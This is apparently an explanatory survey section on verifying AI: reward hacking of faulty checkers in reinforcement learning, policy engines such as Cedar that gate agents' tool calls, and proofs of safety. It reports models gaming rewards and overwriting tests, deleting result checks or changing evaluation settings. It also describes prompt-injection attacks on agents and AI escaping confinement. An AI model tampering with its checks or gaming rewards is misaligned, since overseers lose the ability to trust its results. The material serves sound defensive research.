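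When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut the share of such answers to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, its share ended at 16% on average, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With larger training steps, the share of the wrong answer that passed on every problem grew by 60 percentage points, while the share of those that passed on only one still shrank. With even larger steps, both shares grew.

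This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If an answer passes on one problem and fails on 63 others, the failures make it less likely on all of them, but an answer that passes on every problem has no failures to make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

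They offer this as an untested hypothesis about larger models. It fits the other results well. Random noise doesn't favor any particular answer, but a list of train names or the word "python" passes on every task. In the factory, "P2 supplies T1" passes for every note, so training would probably amplify it. If a typing error made the checker accept one wrong record for a single note, training would be more likely to suppress that record.

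### Training with the grammar switched on

A grammar can also be active during training. When it masks invalid tokens, every finished output has a valid form, so a reward for validity would be the same for all outputs and the model would learn nothing from it. *GrammarRL* therefore uses the grammar only to generate outputs and takes its reward from a frozen copy of the original model.

For each input, the model generates three outputs under the mask, and *beam search*, which extends several partial outputs in parallel, adds a fourth. The frozen copy scores each output without the mask, using two rewards. The direct reward measures how probable the output is given the input. The reverse reward measures how probable the input is given the output, which penalizes outputs that leave information out. Training favors the outputs that score higher than the others in the group.

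The table shows scores out of 100 for a model with eight billion parameters. All cases used the grammar, and the trained models generated each output once, without beam search.

| Task | Untrained | Untrained, beam search | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to sign-language notation | 61.1 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Classifying research abstracts | 47.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 56.0 |
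| Finding names in text | 75.2 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 59.7 | 78.7 |

Across the three tasks and three model sizes, training with both rewards raised the score of ordinary masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points and required no extra work when the model is in use. It is attractive for a grammar that seldom changes, since a new grammar requires new training.

Training on the reverse reward alone cut the name-finding score by more than 15 points, although every output was grammatical. Each reward on its own encouraged a different shortcut, with the direct reward favoring generic outputs and the reverse reward favoring certain structural tokens. A mask keeps outputs grammatical during training, but the model can still exploit a reward that measures meaning poorly.

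### Keeping the checker out of the model's reach

A model with access to the checker's files can tamper with the test. Helff and colleagues cite earlier reports of models that overwrote tests, deleted the lines that check results, or altered the scoring function. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026. A checker therefore has to run where the model being checked can't alter it.

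### Auditing before and during training

Isolation doesn't help if the checker's rule is faulty, so developers also need to look for faults before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error on prepared examples and noting whether the checker is optimistic. A short trial run then shows how often all the rewards in a group are equal. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes *fuzzing* the checker, or feeding it many generated inputs to find wrong answers that pass. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that a checker accepts printed text as evidence that a program works.

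The number of wrong answers a checker accepts is a poor guide to which faults to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many wrongly accepted answers. One removed a fault shared by all the problems, and the other removed scattered faults. True accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher when the training steps were larger.

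Auditors can't anticipate every habit a model will develop, and the training records won't reveal the ones they missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even complete records don't help detect wrongly accepted answers, because they contain only the checker's verdicts. Somebody has to judge a sample of outputs independently, and the paper derives a way to use those judgments to correct the training. The renaming test provides a similar check automatically. A language model can also judge whether each answer meets the intent of the request, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this requires running another model throughout training.

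An exact reward can help even if it is impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and an exact one. Using the exact checker every tenth step was mostly enough when the fault alone would only have stopped progress early. With the "python" fault, accuracy still collapsed at that interval, and preventing the collapse took an exact reward every second step. In most cases the models kept the behavior that triggered the fault but combined it with correct reasoning.

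An exact reward also teaches any error in the specification. CLEVER's faulty encryption task, for instance, would reward a model for learning to decrypt.

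## Can a deterministic checker keep an AI agent within bounds?

An *AI agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that send email, transfer money or start a pump. It requests each action as structured text, so a deterministic checker can test the request before the tool runs. The checker can reliably enforce rules about which tools the agent uses and what it uses them on. Ruling out harm is much harder, because harm can depend on the order of the actions and on facts that the rules leave out.

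### How a policy engine decides

An agent's request to use a tool is a *tool call*. It contains the tool's name and typed arguments, so a schema can describe it. A *policy engine* checks each call against written rules before it reaches the tool, and allows or blocks it. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source policy engine. Cedar is a policy language that Amazon released with its own engine.

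*AutoCedar* (2026) explains the four parts of a Cedar request: the *principal* (who is acting), the action, the *resource* (what the action affects) and the *context* (the circumstances). A schema declares the types and attributes that rules can mention, and Cedar's validator rejects a rule that uses an undeclared one. These two rules control who can start a pump in the factory:

```
permit (principal in Role::"MaintenanceAgent",
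        action == Action::"startPump", resource is Pump)
when { resource.registered };

forbid (principal in Role::"MaintenanceAgent",
        action == Action::"startPump", resource)
when { context.minutesSinceManualChange < 60 };
```

The second rule resembles an example in *OpenKedge* (2026) that stops less trusted agents from changing anything a person changed in the past hour.

| The agent's call | Verdict | Reason |
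|---|---|---|
| Start P1, which nobody has touched since yesterday | Allow | The first rule permits it |
| Start P1, which an engineer adjusted ten minutes ago | Block | A "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule |
| Start P9 | Block | P9 isn't registered |
| Delete the maintenance log | Block | No rule permits it |

The last verdict depends on Cedar's default of denying any request that no rule permits. *Brain API* (2026) points out that some other engines allow whatever no rule forbids. In those engines, the same two rules would let the agent start P9 and delete the log.

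A policy engine doesn't read the agent's conversation, so nothing written there can override its rules. This helps against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The facts behind a decision must also come from a reliable source. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an engine that uses only the results of real tool calls and what the user has written, never the agent's own claims. The paper also warns that an engine will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written.

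### How much simple rules can stop

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the requirements in three tests of agents that work in a single domain and found that rules could enforce 74% of them. Of the requirements that rules could enforce, 95% needed only simple checks, such as checking before the agent cancels a trip whether the passenger has already flown part of it.

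When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the rate on one test from 52% to 20%, but leaking one patient database could still do serious damage. Enforcing the requirements with rules eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from a blocked call what went wrong while it can still choose a safe alternative.

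One of the tests, MedAgentBench, has agents work with medical records. Hong and colleagues gave it a policy of 88 rules and wrote checks for 23 of them by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the same policy into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether it matched the original. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar engine.

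| Requests | Agent's tools | Runs that broke one of the 23 rules | Runs that Cedar blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General web requests | 39% | 30% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 23% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools and 23 checks | 0% | 56% |
| Adversarial | General web requests | 78% | 72% |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 62% | 82% |
| Adversarial | Typed tools and 23 checks | 0% | 86% |

Typed tools alone prevented some violations. The zeros follow from the design, because the checks block every violation of those 23 rules. The last column is harder to interpret. With the 23 checks in place, Cedar still blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, and 82 of the 214 that didn't try to. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change.

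Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how much useful work these blocks prevented, so an engine that blocked every change would score about as well. NeSyC similarly avoided needless repairs by waiting. In field tests, Mondl and colleagues found that very narrow rules can lead developers to turn off the protection altogether. Amazon also lets people write agent policies in ordinary language, according to documentation they cite, so this problem is likely to arise outside research too.

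### A harmful sequence of permitted calls

Cedar judges each request separately. Suppose tank T1 has a capacity of 1,000 liters and contains 600. Pump P1 adds 50 liters a minute, and an outlet valve can drain water at the same rate. The maintenance agent has permission to close the outlet, which it needs for inspections, and to start P1, which it needs for refilling. If it closes the outlet and then starts P1, the tank overflows eight minutes later.

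Forbidding either action would stop legitimate work. The engineer can instead use a finite automaton like those in constrained decoding, but one that reads tool calls rather than characters. Its states record whether the outlet is open and whether pump P1 is running, and it blocks any call that would leave the pump running with the outlet closed.

| The agent's calls, in order | Rules for single calls | Rule for the sequence |
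|---|---|---|
| Close the outlet | Allow | Allow |
| Start P1 | Allow | Block |
| Open the outlet | Allow | Allow |
| Start P1 | Allow | Allow |

If a worker closes the valve by hand, an automaton that follows only the agent's calls will have the wrong state. A sensor on the valve would fix this. Software could then pass the valve's position to Cedar as context, so that even rules for single calls could prevent the overflow. Other rules do depend on history, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rules need trustworthy records of where each piece of data came from.

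*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives examples from business. An agent may have to check the refund policy before it pays a refund, leave a file unchanged after a money-laundering check, or ask for confirmation before it sends anything after reading untrusted content. The researchers built four harmful sequences from individually legitimate calls. Their automaton caught all four and raised no false alarms on the compliant versions, while a guard that checked each call separately caught none. The researchers chose the sequences to demonstrate this difference, so the result doesn't show how common such sequences are.

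*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) moves such rules into constrained decoding, so that the model generates only calls that comply.

### A new policy for each task

Fixed rules can work for an agent with a fixed job, but a personal assistant needs rules that depend on the task. For example, a payment is appropriate if the user asked for a refund, but not if they asked for a summary of their inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system, developed mainly at Google, in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. This model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an instruction planted in an email can't influence it.

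The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, with conditions on their arguments. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It can then send money only to a sender on that list and only in an amount that the sender paid.

Sometimes a task's requirements aren't known until the agent has begun. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching the page. The policy-writing model then reads the page and writes the rest of the policy. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore change the policy, but could also just add a task. A language model judges a few conditions, such as whether an email summarizes a document faithfully, but even if it is mistaken, it can't permit anything the deterministic rules forbid.

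Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies in the worst case, where an attacker fully controls the agent and every judge gives the attacker's preferred answer. They looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, Sapien's policies blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of allowed tools for each task blocked 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, Sapien blocked 62% to 85%, about twice as many as the simple list. Agents with Sapien's policies completed only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy, and 43 instead of 45 in 80 runs on Toolathlon.

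The Toolathlon attacks were harder to block because they used the same tools as the task. In one, the user wants a file that summarizes interview feedback, and the attacker wants that file to report a rejection as "strong hire". Both require the same call to write the same file, and only the meaning of the text differs.

Some tasks were lost because the policy-writing model guessed wrong about data it hadn't seen. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". Sapien also can't help if an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, and a vague request produces a loose policy. All these figures come from benchmarks, so they don't measure the rate of harm in deployed systems.

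### From permitted actions to proofs of safety

A policy engine guarantees that an agent follows certain rules, but not that following them is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
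- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

If $W$ is a set of possible world models and $\pi$ is the system that chooses the actions, one form of the guarantee is

$$P_w(\pi \text{ breaks the specification}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable risk. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate, including too many possibilities rather than too few.

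For the tank, the specification could be that the water never exceeds 1,000 liters while the outlet is closed. Suppose the gauge reads 600 liters and can be wrong by 20, and P1 adds between 45 and 55 liters a minute. After $t$ minutes, the tank contains at most

$$620 + 55t$$

liters, so P1 can safely run for 6.9 minutes. The single best estimate gave eight minutes, and the difference is the price of the guarantee. If the engineer knew only that P1 adds less than 200 liters a minute, the limit would fall to 1.9 minutes.

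In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro similarly propose that people build software and hardware that come with proofs of safety. Proposals of this kind include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro suggests that an untrusted AI could supply designs with proofs, and a small trusted program would check the proofs.

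Tegmark also wants to replace some neural networks with ordinary programs. His talk *Provably Safe AI* describes software that extracted a Python program from a network trained to add numbers. Researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but he thinks the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area and notes that a guarantee can cover only some parts of a system.

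### Safeguarded AI changes direction

ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has committed £59 million to a program based on these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper* that verifies its actions.

In November 2025, ARIA canceled a phase that would have trained specialized AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the needed abilities anyway. The program's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million for that phase into tools for modeling and verification. Ammann also concedes in the plan that timely international agreement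 on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. As of December 2026, it is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists active theoretical work, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents. The program is due to end in late 2027. Verified software would make attacks by AI agents harder, but most of this work doesn't try to prove that a general-purpose agent's actions are safe.

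### What a proof about the world would need

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols and don't establish that the symbols match the world. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

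In the tank example, suppose a worker puts a running hose into T1. The tank can then overflow even though the proof is still valid, because the world model doesn't include the hose.

Many harms are also much harder to model than a tank. To prove that a DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, a verifier would need to know what the sequence does in a human body. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Measurement is another obstacle, since scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to record a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says proving a DNA sequence safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

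Social harm may not have an agreed definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, a verifier would need a definition that covers such cases and a model of everyone who might see the chatbot's answers.

Even a good proof describes only a design, so a buyer has to establish that the actual machine matches it, with no defects or hidden changes. The buyer also has to trust the proof's kernel, axioms and definitions, as with any formal proof. If the machine is a chatbot running on a company's servers, the user can't inspect it.

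One commenter on Dickson's essay raises a problem that exists even when everything is software. An agent could send a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and trigger an unknown bug. As in the valve and pump example, the danger comes from a combination of actions, but here nobody can write the rule in advance because nobody knows which combination to forbid.

Useful open-ended work may not fit any checkable format either. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agents' security and safety and found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The few tests with verifiable requirements all concerned agents in a single domain. Better benchmarks could state more requirements, but it is hard to see what rule would define a good answer to "help me reorganize my department". Hatfield-Dodds supports using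 AI to build verified tools, but argues that relying on such tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive.

### What the replies establish

Defenders answer that they don't need to model everything. A commenter critical of Dickson's essay points out that the proposal for DNA synthesizers requires a narrower check than determining whether a sequence is harmless. A synthesizer could block sequences that match a list of known pathogens without simulating a body. This guarantee would be useful, although it wouldn't cover a new pathogen.

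Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. No program can verify every other program, but this doesn't matter if engineers build only what they can verify. Software provides good evidence for this. Ammann cites an American military research program in which expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The verified components, which included the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks.

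Securing infrastructure doesn't confine an AI that can build its own elsewhere. When another commenter raised this, Omohundro agreed that AI systems in hiding could be a huge problem. His long-term design requires all AI to run on one proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that is in place the most dangerous.

Conservative limits can protect against errors of a known size, as in the tank, but not against a cause that the model omits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their environment whose errors they can measure and include in a proof. Yu (2026) cautions in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to harmful decisions.

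AI could also help people write the specifications. Dickson expected little help with modeling before superintelligence. He thought AI would likely become good at finding proofs, and it has since become extremely good at this, but finding proofs was never his main concern. Claude's audit of CLEVER is better evidence that AI can help with specifications, since it found faults in half of the reference specifications. However, those specifications could be compared with short task descriptions, while a requirement like "don't harm society" has no such description to check against. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still need to review.

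*Runtime monitoring* can catch some of what the model leaves out. Software compares observations with the model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. If the hose adds 30 liters a minute, T1 could fill at 85 liters a minute while P1 runs, although the model allows at most 55. A monitor could detect this within a minute and stop P1, but the hose would keep running, so the backup also has to open the outlet. Monitoring therefore works only if the harm develops slowly enough to detect in time and a safe response exists. It can't help once an agent has emailed stolen data, because the harm is immediate and no safe response remains.

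### An agent that looks for its own mistakes

A newer method does without a formal specification. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), published in November, a model tries to show that its own proposed action is wrong. The method, BlackSwan, applies to any action that changes something:

1. The model predicts what the action will achieve.
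2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before it gathers any new evidence.
3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen, or uses tools that only read data.
4. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the model drafts a different action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the guests. The agent could confirm the total and the guest list and still charge someone who had messaged to cancel. A policy engine would allow the charge unless someone had written a rule about cancellations. A model that looks for ways the charge could be wrong might check the messages.

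Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. On its 417 hardest tasks, the same model completed 58.4% without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best rival method, which looks for evidence that an action is right, reached 69.8%. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, but the agent could revise each rejected action and continue, unlike in the blocked runs of the Cedar replay. In a comparison without extended reasoning, accuracy was 81.6% with the suspicions written down beforehand and 72.7% when the model formed them during the test.

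BlackSwan's extra checks made it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the basic agent on three of the four models tested. It also lets an action proceed when it can't resolve a suspicion, whereas a policy engine can block anything it can't approve. The model that proposes the action also raises the suspicions and judges the evidence, so an attacker who controls the model could also control the check.

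Oh and colleagues say that the method reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, and that agents with access to real accounts need other safeguards. For the dinner bill, a policy engine could cap each charge at $100 and allow charges only to people on the invitation, regardless of the model's output about who came.
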